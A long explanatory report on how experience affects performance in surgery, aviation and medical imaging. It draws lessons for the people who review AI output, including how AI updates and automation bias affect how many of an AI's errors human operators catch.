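High-volume surgeons may have lower death rates because doctors refer more patients to surgeons who are already safer. Luft and colleagues suggested this explanation, called selective referral, in 1979. Suppose one surgeon has always had a 2% death rate and another 6%, and neither improves. If local doctors know this, they may send 150 patients a year to the first and 30 to the second. A researcher who compares the two will find that the high-volume surgeon has one-third the death rate, even though practice did not cause the difference.

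They also argued that concentrating certain operations in fewer hospitals would be worthwhile whatever the cause. This is right to the extent that patients benefit from going to the better surgeon, however that surgeon became better. But if referral is the explanation, giving the 6% surgeon more patients would only cause more deaths. Organisations that use AI face the same choice between selecting good overseers and giving everyone more practice, and a simple comparison would produce the same data whether selection or practice explained the difference.

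Emergencies help test whether referral explains the relation between experience and outcomes, because patients have little chance to choose their surgeon. A torn aorta is often fatal within days, and Hou and colleagues note that whoever is on duty may have to operate. Death rates still fell as these surgeons gained experience, which is hard to explain by referral. Hip fractures are also urgent, but their outcomes have a weak relation to volume or none. This could mean that referral produces much of the relation elsewhere, or, more simply, that hip surgery is routine and the patients are frail. Both explanations fit equally well.

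A third possibility is that large hospitals are better at saving patients after something has gone wrong. If every death follows a complication, then

P(death) = P(complication) · P(death after a complication)

A large hospital and a small one might both have complications in 20% of operations. If 10% of the patients with complications die at the large hospital and 25% at the small one, the overall death rates are 2% and 5%, even though the surgeons operate equally well. The large hospital may save more of these patients because it has an intensive care unit with experienced staff at night.

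Better rescue probably explains part of the relation for some operations, but it can't explain all of it. The 2003 Medicare study found that, for most operations, low-volume surgeons had higher death rates than high-volume surgeons regardless of their hospital's volume. Complications also vary with volume, and rescue can begin only after a complication has occurred. *Volume creates value* (Svarts, Thorell and Engwall, 2022) analysed 52,703 weight-loss operations at 51 Swedish hospitals. Every additional 100 operations a year was associated with 22% lower odds of a serious complication during surgery and 13% lower odds of one in the following 30 days.

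The Swedish study does less to rule out the referral explanation, because its estimate mixes differences between hospitals with changes inside them. The team cites a German study that concluded volume was the driving factor, but acknowledges that others think good hospitals attract more patients. The Swedish data also support the earlier warning about using speed to measure learning. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 60% of the variation in operating time but only about 5% of the variation in complications, so a hospital can be consistently fast without being much safer.

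The most direct test of whether practice makes hospitals safer is to follow the same hospitals and see whether their results improve as they take on more patients. Payet, Polazzi and colleagues (2020), in *Influence of trends in hospital volume over time on patient outcomes*, did this for 759,928 patients at 694 French hospitals between 2010 and 2014. For each of ten procedures, they grouped the hospitals by whether their volume was growing, shrinking or stable, and compared how rates of death, repeat operations and unplanned readmissions changed over the five years.

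For most procedures, growing hospitals didn't improve and shrinking hospitals didn't get worse. In bowel surgery, for instance, the yearly trend in deaths at growing hospitals was 1.01 times the trend at stable ones, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.08. The exceptions included deaths after removal of the oesophagus, which fell over time at growing hospitals, and repeat operations after coronary bypass, which became rarer where volume grew and more common where it shrank. But only ten of the study's roughly 120 comparisons looked significant, and chance alone would be expected to produce around six.

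This counts somewhat against the idea that practice makes a hospital safer, but it doesn't refute the idea that practice makes a surgeon safer. A hospital can grow by hiring another surgeon, without giving anyone on the staff more practice. The changes in volume may also have been too small or too recent to have a visible effect. The average French hospital that did pancreatic surgery performed only about seven such operations a year, so even a large percentage increase would have meant only a few more patients. Payet and colleagues did not have the records of individual surgeons needed to settle the question.

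The evidence that practice improves results is strongest for individual surgeons during their first few dozen or few hundred difficult operations. There is much less evidence that any increase in volume improves results. An employer who wants to know whether practice is making its AI reviewers safer should therefore track each reviewer over time, rather than infer it from its busiest reviewers being its best.

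### The "killing zone" for pilots

Surgical studies mostly find that beginners do worst, but a well-known claim about private pilots is that the worst period comes somewhat later. Paul Craig, a flight instructor and researcher, argued in *The Killing Zone* (2001) that pilots are in most danger between 50 and 350 hours of flying. By then they have mastered the controls and feel confident, but they have little experience of rare and difficult situations. According to General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026), the book's third edition repeats this range on the basis of 40 years of accident reports.

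The explanation is plausible and, if true, would matter for AI oversight. Student pilots fly under supervision, so the danger may rise when the supervision ends. Similarly, a reviewer who has just finished a training period could be more confident than their knowledge of the system's rarer errors justifies.

Craig's evidence, however, was a count of accidents at each level of experience, which depends on how many pilots are at that level. If every pilot had a 0.5% chance of an accident each year, 20,000 pilots with 50 to 350 hours would have about 100 accidents a year, while 2,000 pilots with 2,000 to 2,300 hours would have about ten. A chart of accidents would peak among the less experienced pilots even though experience made no difference to risk. Real pilot numbers also fall as hours increase, because flying is expensive and many people give it up.

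William Knecht, a researcher at the US Federal Aviation Administration, first tested whether a smooth curve could describe the counts. In *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012), he fitted several curves to eight sets of accidents from 1983 to 2011 in general aviation, which is civil flying other than airline and charter services. The curves fitted well, explaining 86% to 99% of the variation in the counts, but they suggested that Craig's range was too narrow. Among pilots in fatal accidents between 1983 and 2000, the median experience was about 340 hours for those without an instrument rating (the qualification to fly by instruments in cloud and poor visibility) and about 1,135 hours for those with one. Nearly half of the pilots without the rating were therefore at or beyond the top of Craig's range.

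A good fit to the accident counts does not measure risk, so Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, compared instrument-rated pilots who had serious or fatal accidents with similar pilots who had none. The numbers of pilots in the two groups rose and fell together across the range of experience, with a correlation of 0.845, so the number of pilots at each level could account for about 71% of the variation in the accident counts.

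To remove this effect, Knecht grouped pilots into 100-hour bands of experience and divided the number who had accidents in each band by the number of pilots in it. The data covered 67,687 pilots and 1,868 accidents over 4.65 years. Risk still rose early in a pilot's career, peaked and then declined slowly, and the higher risk seemed to last well beyond 2,000 hours. At about 250 hours, a pilot without an instrument rating had a risk of roughly 1 in 150 a year.

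Knecht called these conclusions tentative. There were so few pilots with thousands of hours that a single accident could sharply raise a group's accident rate, and the method gave these groups little weight. The estimates are reasonably reliable only up to about 250 hours for pilots without an instrument rating and 500 for those with one. The finding that risk stays high past 2,000 hours therefore comes from the part of the curve with the weakest data.

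### Accidents per pilot and per hour flown

Knecht's rates also count accidents per pilot without adjusting for how much each pilot flew that year. Knecht assumed that all pilots fly the same number of hours a year, acknowledging that this is false for any individual but expecting large samples to even out the differences. Large samples will do so only if annual flying time is unrelated to experience. If pilots with 300 total hours fly more each year than pilots with 80, they will have more accidents each year even if every hour is equally safe, and the curve will have a hump that overconfidence did not cause.

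The totals in Knecht's data show how much the choice of measure can matter. The yearly figures in the table below are calculated from each group's accident count, number of pilots and estimated flight hours.

| | Instrument-rated | Not instrument-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 28,360 | 39,327 |
| Serious or fatal accidents in 4.65 years | 832 | 1,036 |
| Accidents per 100 pilots per year | 0.63 | 0.57 |
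| Hours flown per pilot per year | 275 | 67 |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 2.3 | 8.5 |

Pilots without an instrument rating had more accidents in total and almost four times as many per hour flown, but slightly fewer per pilot. Instrument-rated pilots flew about four times as much, so looking only at accidents per pilot could make the additional qualification seem useless or even harmful.

In its *26th Nall Report*, a review of general aviation accidents, the AOPA Air Safety Institute prefers to measure accidents per 100,000 flight hours because the amount of flying can change substantially from year to year. But the hours are estimates, taken from an annual survey of aircraft activity. Knecht estimated yearly hours by doubling what pilots had reported for the previous six months. Some instrument-rated pilots also fly for a living, and their logged hours include commercial flights, which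 are much safer. If the total included those hours but excluded accidents on commercial flights, the true gap between the two groups is smaller than it appears in the table.

Even an accurate count of hours would be incomplete, because take-offs and landings are among the most dangerous parts of a flight. A pilot who makes ten short trips runs more risk than one who spends the same time on a single long one. *Pilot Age and Accident Rates Report 4*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, recommended collecting from pilots the number of take-offs and landings and the share of their hours they flew under each set of rules. It also recommended a single identifier for each pilot across all safety databases, and Knecht was still asking for this in 2015.

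Hours at work would be an even cruder measure for people who review AI output, because they can miss an error only when the AI makes one, and some AI systems make errors more often than others.

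## Records on new teams, new equipment and gaps in practice

A surgeon who starts work at another hospital keeps the skills learned at the old one but loses familiar colleagues, equipment and routines. If patients do worse at the new hospital, some of what looked like general experience was knowledge of the old workplace. An operator whose AI system has just changed is in a similar position. Researchers have measured how much of a surgeon's experience carries over between hospitals, colleagues and devices, and how quickly it fades between operations. Work on AI updates is newer and consists mostly of experiments.

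### Surgeons who work at several hospitals

Some heart surgeons in Pennsylvania operated at two or more hospitals in the same months, so Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, could compare a surgeon's results across hospitals without waiting for anyone to change jobs. An earlier version, *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (2003), covers more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons worked at more than one hospital.

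The outcome was death in hospital, adjusted for the patient's condition. When a surgeon had done about 18 more operations at a hospital in the previous quarter, the surgeon's patients there had a 0.34 percentage point lower chance of death, against a typical rate of 1.8%. Ten more operations at other hospitals lowered it by 0.01 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Ten extra cases at the same hospital cut the odds of death by about 10%, while ten extra cases elsewhere cut them by less than 1%. The second estimate is consistent with anything from a 10% fall to a 9% rise, so the study gives good evidence that recent practice elsewhere helps less, but not that it has no benefit. The study also provides little evidence about the basic skill that surgeons acquire in training and use at every hospital.

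One explanation is that the surgeon is familiar with the staff and the operating room. Another is that a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may have the influence to get its best nurses and anaesthetists. Huckman and Pisano tested for influence by adding the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to the model. Volume at the hospital still mattered, but its advantage over volume elsewhere was no longer statistically significant, so influence may account for part of the result.

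The kind of experience matters too. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 heart and chest surgeons through more than 6,500 procedures in the ten years after a new technique appeared. Experience with the technique itself improved performance more than experience with related operations did, but its benefit carried over less well to other hospitals.

### Colleagues who have worked together before

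Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, studied pairs of doctors instead of hospitals. The data came from a 20% sample of Medicare patients between 2008 and 2016 who had bypass surgery or a procedure that widens a blocked heart artery with a balloon and a stent. One doctor performs the procedure, and others look after the patient before and afterwards. Chen counted how often the doctor performing the procedure had previously worked with the others.

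Doctors who get on well may choose to work together, and their patients may differ from other doctors' patients. Chen therefore focused on patients who arrived through the emergency department, because hospitals usually set doctors' schedules weeks in advance and these patients cannot wait for a preferred team. An increase of one standard deviation in shared experience lowered deaths within 30 days by 0.6 percentage points for the stent procedure and 1.0 points for bypass surgery, or 10% and 12% of the average rates.

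A doctor's own experience was a poor substitute for shared experience. The doctor performing the stent procedure would have needed individual experience four standard deviations above the average before shared experience stopped mattering. One explanation from interviews was that ward doctors who know the surgeon report a complication promptly instead of leaving the surgeon to discover it days later. Some of the benefit of familiarity may therefore come from better rescue after something has gone wrong.

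Two doctors who work together learn about each other, but when an AI system keeps no memory of its operator, only the operator learns. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), a small experiment, found that all-human teams gained more from repeated sessions than teams with an AI member. But a human expert secretly controlled the "AI", so the difference may come from how people treat a partner they believe to be a machine.

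### New versions of a device

The closest surgical equivalent of a software update is a new version of an implant. In *Variety and Experience*, Ramdas, Saleh and colleagues (2018) studied hip replacements, in which a surgeon combines several parts, each available in many versions. A surgeon's first use of certain versions lengthened the operation by at least 32.4%, even if the surgeon was experienced. For some parts, operations also took about 3.4% longer when the time since the surgeon had last used that version was at the 75th percentile rather than the median.

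In the online appendix, which covers 483 operations, Ramdas and colleagues found a clear delay for a new version of the stem, which goes into the thigh bone, but none for a new version of the head, the ball on top of the stem. The delay with a new stem was still noticeable at the third use. A surgeon's total number of operations had no significant effect once the model included experience with the particular versions.

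As in the hernia trial, the first recorded use might not have been the surgeon's first, so the researchers simulated the missing history. However, they measured duration rather than failure.

Leta, Fasig and colleagues (2025), in *Surgeon Learning Curve With Selection of New Total Knee Arthroplasty Implants*, counted actual failures. They followed 60,923 knee replacements by 71 American surgeons who had changed from one implant to another, and recorded how many patients needed a further operation to replace the implant for reasons other than infection. Among surgeons who moved to a new model from the same manufacturer, the rates after eight years were:

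| Implant | Replaced within eight years |
|---|---|
| Old model | 1.9% |
| New model, first 50 operations | 2.8% |
| New model, operations 51 to 100 | 2.0% |
| New model, operations 101 to 150 | 1.6% |
| New model, later operations | 1.8% |

After adjustment, the risk in the first 50 operations was 37% higher than with the old model, with an interval from 1% to 86%. This could reflect a short learning curve, or a problem with one component of one new implant, a tray fixed to the shin bone that was already suspected of coming loose. When Leta and colleagues left out the operations that used this tray, the difference was no longer significant. Surgeons who changed manufacturer showed no significant increase either, although they had more to relearn.

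As with the tray, early adopters of a new product are unfamiliar with it while it still has undiscovered faults, so it is hard to tell which caused a failure. A rise in failures after an AI update could likewise come from a worse model or from operators who have not yet learned how the updated model fails, and the two causes have different remedies.

Other device studies have mixed results. *The learning curve for adopting hip resurfacing* reports that experienced hip surgeons who took up resurfacing, which caps the joint instead of replacing it, had complications in 5.6% of their first 25 cases and 1.6% of the next 25. *Improved Pain and Function, Low Complication Rates, and 95% Patient Satisfaction* found no detectable learning curve with a new knee implant, but called for larger samples to assess complications and repeat operations. A bigger change in technique probably takes more experience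 to learn than a new version of a familiar part.

### Days away from operating

Bainbridge argued that unused skills decay, and surgical records give an idea of how fast. Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, examined 56,315 bypass operations by 188 Pennsylvania surgeons between 2006 and 2010. They compared each surgeon's operations with one another and found that every additional day away from the operating room raised the patient's risk of dying in hospital by up to 0.067 percentage points, or 2.4% of the average risk. That increase would be too small for any single hospital to notice. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), Helmchen put it at about 70 more deaths per extra day among 100,000 patients, of whom about 2,700 would die anyway.

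Surgeons might schedule easier or harder patients for their first day back, which would distort the comparison. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with 9,853 emergency patients of 93 high-volume surgeons. The effect was about six times larger, at 0.398 percentage points a day.

Extending these daily figures to a long absence would be a mistake, because the harm seems to build up quickly and then slow down. At 2.4% a day, a month away would raise the risk of death by about 70%. An earlier Taiwanese study, which Hockenberry and Helmchen summarise, found that the risk was 11% to 14% higher after breaks of 3 to 14 days and 22% higher after more than 15 days, compared with breaks of two days or less.

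Hospital costs fell slightly as the gap grew. The researchers infer that surgeons returning from a break overlook complications, because noticing complications but treating them badly would have raised costs. They did not observe this directly. Time since the last operation of any sort mattered more than time since the last bypass, which suggests that related work preserves much of the skill. If the same is true of people who review AI output, a reviewer back from leave may miss more errors even though the AI has not changed, and reading cases without AI might be enough to prevent this.

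Beginners can improve despite gaps in practice. *Dataset and Analysis of Long-Term Skill Acquisition in Robot-Assisted Minimally Invasive Surgery* (2025) describes 18 trainee surgeons who practised three tasks on models once a month for six months. They improved at all three, though how much they forgot between sessions varied by task and measure.

### How an AI update can make a team worse

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, imagine a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, where the doctor still trusts it.

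To test the idea, the researchers built an online game in which workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI adviser, initially right 80% of the time, recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed for them, which earned nothing. The adviser's errors followed a simple pattern, such as always misjudging blue squares, and workers could learn this pattern from the result of each round.

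After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised the adviser's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, the teams did better. When it also introduced errors on objects the adviser used to get right, they did worse than teams whose adviser had not improved, until the workers learned the new pattern.

This follows from the payoffs. A worker who knew the old version's error pattern perfectly earned an average of 3.2 cents per object, while one who accepted everything earned nothing. Suppose all the new version's errors fall on objects the old version got right. The knowledgeable worker, still avoiding only the objects the old version got wrong, now earns 0.2 cents per object, less than the 1 cent earned by the worker who accepts everything.

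The game exaggerates the effect of an update because Bansal and colleagues made the correct answers random, so workers could not recognise a bad recommendation from the object itself. A radiologist can recognise one using knowledge of the field, which an update doesn't change. The game was also easier than ordinary work because workers learned at once whether each recommendation had been right, while an operator may never find out.

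### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues propose a score for how well an update preserves what users have learned. The developer runs the old and new versions on the same cases with known answers, keeps only the cases that the old version got right, and calculates the share that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors.

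Suppose the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and two candidate updates each get 940 right. Update A fixes 50 of the 100 old errors and introduces 10 new ones, so C is 890/900, or 98.9%. Update B fixes 90 old errors and introduces 50 new ones, so C is 850/900, or 94.4%.

The example also includes an operator who has learned where the old version tended to fail. The operator catches 80% of errors in those places but only 10% elsewhere. For simplicity, the operator never makes a correct output wrong and does not yet know that anything has changed.

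| Per 1,000 cases | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Errors of the old kind | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| New errors | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Compatibility score | n/a | 98.9% | 94.4% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 68% | 22% |
| Team failure rate | 2.0% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Both updates reduce the AI's errors by 40%. Update A barely changes the team failure rate, because the operator would have caught most of the errors it removes. Update B more than doubles the team failure rate. A developer who compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer either update.

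Update B's score of 94.4% sounds high but is close to the lowest possible with these accuracies, 93.3%, which would mean that all 60 errors were new. The score also gives harmless and fatal new errors the same weight, and it doesn't account for whether the operator was likely to check the case. Bansal and colleagues therefore define local compatibility, which measures only whether the update introduces errors where a particular user trusts the system. A follow-up, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tailors the training of an update to individual users.

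Ordinary training is not designed to preserve compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The larger data set improved every model, but compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. A typical update may not add this much training data, so the scores show that compatibility can be low after an update but don't predict how current systems will score.

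Developers can train for compatibility by minimising

L_c = L + λ · D

where L is the usual penalty for errors, D is an extra penalty that applies only to cases the old version got right, and λ sets its weight. In their tests, raising λ at first bought compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but pushing for very high compatibility cost more.

### What users do after a model changes

Recent research covers users' expectations more than failures. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined the chat logs of 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models. The variety of their phrasing differed significantly between their last sessions with the old model and their first with the new one, which the researchers interpret as a possible return to exploration. Exploring would be a sensible response to a new system, but these people had chosen to switch.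 An operator whose employer updates the software overnight may have no reason to explore.

People can also carry trust over to tasks or systems that don't warrant it. In the simulations of *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants whose opinion of the AI's reliability was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. The experiment changed the task and not the model, but if trust spreads between unrelated tasks, it probably also spreads between two versions of a system with the same name and screen.

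*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes update opacity, in which users cannot tell how an update has changed a system's behaviour. They may defer to the new version simply because it is newer. The paper also notes that team performance eventually recovers as users revise their expectations. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It cites another in which merely announcing an update helped to repair trust after failures. Telling people about a change may therefore help a little, but repaired trust is an improvement only if the new version is trustworthy.

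### How far the surgical comparison holds

Evidence from surgery supports the general claim that experience is partly specific to a workplace, a set of colleagues and a tool. It is a poor guide to how much of an operator's experience stops being useful after an AI update, because a new implant does the same job as the old one by similar means, and the surgeon can tell from the packaging that it is new. After an AI update, the screen may look the same even though the new model fails on cases that the old one handled perfectly.

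Hospitals also introduce implants surgeon by surgeon, so researchers can compare surgeons who have switched with those who have not. An online AI service may move all its users to a new version on the same day, which exposes every operator to unfamiliar errors and leaves researchers without a comparison group.

The most important difference may be how quickly change happens. A hospital team changes gradually and a surgeon may use one implant for years, while a developer may replace an AI model within months. Suppose an operator handles 1,000 cases after Update B before learning its errors, and then catches 80% of them. During those first 1,000 cases, the team has 27 more failures than it would have had with the old version. After that, it fails in 1.2% of cases instead of 2.0%, which is eight fewer failures per thousand, so it needs about 3,400 more cases to offset the extra 27.

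At the Thai radiologists' pace of 31 films a day, the team would need more than six months to do as well as if it had kept the original version. If a similar update arrived every three months, the AI would become more accurate each time, but its operators would let more errors through than if they had never updated.

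## Experiments on practice with AI assistance

Experimenters know the right answer to every case, so they can count how many of the AI's errors people catch, which most organisations can't. They can also assign assistance at random, which keeps the better operators from ending up with different tools or easier cases. But most participants work for only an hour or two and handle fewer cases than the Thai radiologists read in two days.

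### Fact-checkers who became more skilled

Google DeepMind ran the most direct test of whether practice changes the value of AI assistance. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were accurate. Each of the 1,918 sentences had a reference label from trained fact-checkers. The assistant, a second AI system, broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It also gave a confidence score, calculated from how often it reached the same verdict in repeated runs.

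The assistant's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences. In the first wave of the experiment, 475 people working without it were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the people's vote on these sentences and the assistant's verdict on the rest. This lowered the failure rate from 12.3% for the assistant alone to 10.7% for the team. They chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the benefit on new sentences might be somewhat smaller.

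The second wave tested which parts of the assistant's output help people with the difficult sentences. The researchers divided workers into ten groups of about 72. One group had no assistance, and the others saw different parts of the output. The table gives the accuracy of three groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Overall |
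|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% catch rate for raters who saw the verdict is calculated from the other figures in its row. Seeing the verdict and the reasoning helped raters a great deal when the AI was right and did about as much harm per case when it was wrong. Seeing search results and evidence helped when the AI was right and caused no measurable harm when it was wrong. This was the only display that significantly improved overall accuracy.

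In the third wave, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. On the difficult sentences they reached 74.1%, up from 67.3% in the second. Search results and evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, which added the reasoning, verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

People who can see a verdict may rely on it so much that their own skill hardly matters. Raters who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict scored 69.8% in the second wave, and raters who saw the full display scored 70.0% in the third. Unaided raters improved by almost seven points between those waves. If so, the display was no worse than before, but raters lost more by following it because their own skill was now higher.

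However, the comparison between waves does not track individual raters. Jain and colleagues drew all three waves from one recurring pool of workers, and weaker raters may have stopped coming back, which would raise the average without anyone learning. Some workers had also practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Nine of the ten groups in the second wave had assistance, so some raters might have become better at searching by seeing how the assistant searched.

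It is also uncertain whether the evidence display stopped helping. In the second wave, it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.36 (95% interval 1.04 to 1.78). The third-wave estimate, based on majority votes and a slightly larger set of sentences, is 1.09 (0.76 to 1.56), and its interval includes 1.36. The harm from the full display is better established because it appears in a comparison within the third wave, when all the groups worked at about the same time. Raters with the full display had 0.73 times the odds of a correct answer that unaided raters had (0.59 to 0.90). However, third-wave raters could join more than one experiment, so the groups overlapped.

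The paper also reports the accuracy of majority votes in the first wave as 80.6% in the main text and 84.7% in the appendix. The third wave reached 85.8% with fewer votes per sentence. Practice therefore improved the pooled judgment by either 5.2 or 1.1 percentage points. An organisation that has several people check each output might gain much less from their experience than the individual scores suggest.

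### Whether experience protects against bad advice

The older experiments on this question come mostly from aviation. *Automation*, an early report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its danger zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six events, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right and the aid could be wrong.

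Overall, the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They guessed that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. People can evidently follow a machine's wrong advice even when they underestimate its accuracy.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots in simulated modern cockpits also made both kinds of error, missing events and following wrong instructions. In 2010, the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not get rid of complacency.

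Those systems were much simpler than current AI, and a bias found in both groups may not be equally strong in both. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues compared radiologists at three levels of experience. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that they believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

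| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced, but still missed over half. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never read the films without suggestions. The experiment therefore can't show how many of the 12 films they would have misjudged on their own, and some may simply have been difficult. Sánchez adds that the experiment measured reactions to supposed AI advice, not to a product in use.

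The benefit of experience also depends on the AI's error rate. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 films, the formula for the team failure rate gives about 38% for the inexperienced group and 29% for the very experienced. If only 2% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the figures would be about 21% and 18%. Most failures would then come from radiologists changing correct suggestions, and experience made little difference to how often they did that.

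In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries. Each radiologist read every scan once with a commercial AI system and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm.

Without the AI, the three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of these features. With it, they were certain in only 7. The number fell from 18 to 14 for the moderately experienced readers, which could be chance, and stayed at 19 for the very experienced readers. The least experienced readers also gained the most from the AI, as the share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%. Experienced readers found nearly all of them with or without the AI. *Artificial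 intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, on collapsed lungs, likewise suggests that correct alerts help junior doctors most and wrong alerts harm them most, although emergency specialists also improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases.

With three readers at each level, one unusual person could account for much of a group's result. The experiment tested only false alarms, which an operator can examine and reject. When the AI misses something, there is nothing on the screen to examine. Many of Kim and colleagues' readers said they trusted the software not to miss much.

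An AI's misses seem to be harder to catch, even for experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on the full results from July 2026, the readers first worked unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On films where the AI had missed a cancer, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. On normal films that the AI had wrongly flagged, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

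The readers' eye movements changed much less than their detection rate. On the missed cancers, their gaze settled on a point 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and each look was about 4% shorter. A supervisor watching how thoroughly they seemed to work might have noticed no difference. The experiment shows that readers with 14 years of experience can have a large drop in detection, but it included no junior readers, so it can't show whether experience made the drop smaller.

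Operators may also follow the AI even when they notice it is wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with trainee radiologists, gave them wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that the trainees classified correctly, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Fear of legal trouble may be one reason. Some of Kim and colleagues' readers said it would make them feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they did not believe. Practice at reading images is unlikely to remove that concern.

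Explanations of the AI's advice have had inconsistent effects. Human-AI Coevolution, a website that summarises research, describes a simulation in which six breast radiologists followed the AI in 36.1% of the cases where its advice had been made wrong on purpose. The least experienced were the most susceptible. Highlighting the parts of the image behind the advice roughly halved that rate. The DeepMind raters made more mistakes when they could read the assistant's reasoning as well as its wrong verdict. A highlighted patch may be easier to check against the image than a fluent argument is to check against the web, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure that this explains the results.

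### A large experiment with few qualified nurses

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes one of the biggest experiments on AI advice in medicine. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient records and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a predicted chance of an emergency, with AI notes on the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes.

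The researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients. Their own account, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), reports that the best predictions improved this by 53% to 67% and the most misleading reduced it by 96% to 120%. A 100% reduction means participants could no longer tell the two groups apart, and a larger one means they worried more about the other patients than about the emergencies. Adding notes that contradicted the prediction made little difference. Participants working alone had no trouble with some of these cases.

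The result is good evidence that bad advice can make people fail at a task they have shown they can do, but it doesn't establish whether experience helps them resist that advice. Only 12 participants were qualified nurses, and if half of 12 people follow a wrong prediction, the true share among nurses could be between roughly 22% and 78%. The students' clinical training varied, but even the most advanced had far less than a nurse with ten years on a ward. The analysis also adjusted for clinical experience, which helps isolate the effect of the AI but doesn't estimate the effect of experience. Ten cases are also too few for anyone to learn where the AI fails.

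The researchers write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. They attribute this claim to studies in general. The radiology experiments only partly support it, because experience did predict resistance to wrong suggestions, though it far from guaranteed it.

### Warnings, rewards and practice with failures

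Telling people that an AI can be wrong has little effect. The raters in the DeepMind experiment saw several warnings that the assistant could mislead them, and Skitka's students knew their aid was unreliable. The 2010 review concluded that neither instructions nor training prevents automation bias.

A bonus for accuracy did not help much either. Jain and colleagues repeated part of their second wave with a bonus, equal to an hour's pay, for raters who judged at least 80% of sentences correctly. Unaided raters' accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But when raters saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning, their odds of a correct answer were still only about a third of those of unaided raters with the same bonus. So unwillingness to check is not the only reason people follow wrong advice.

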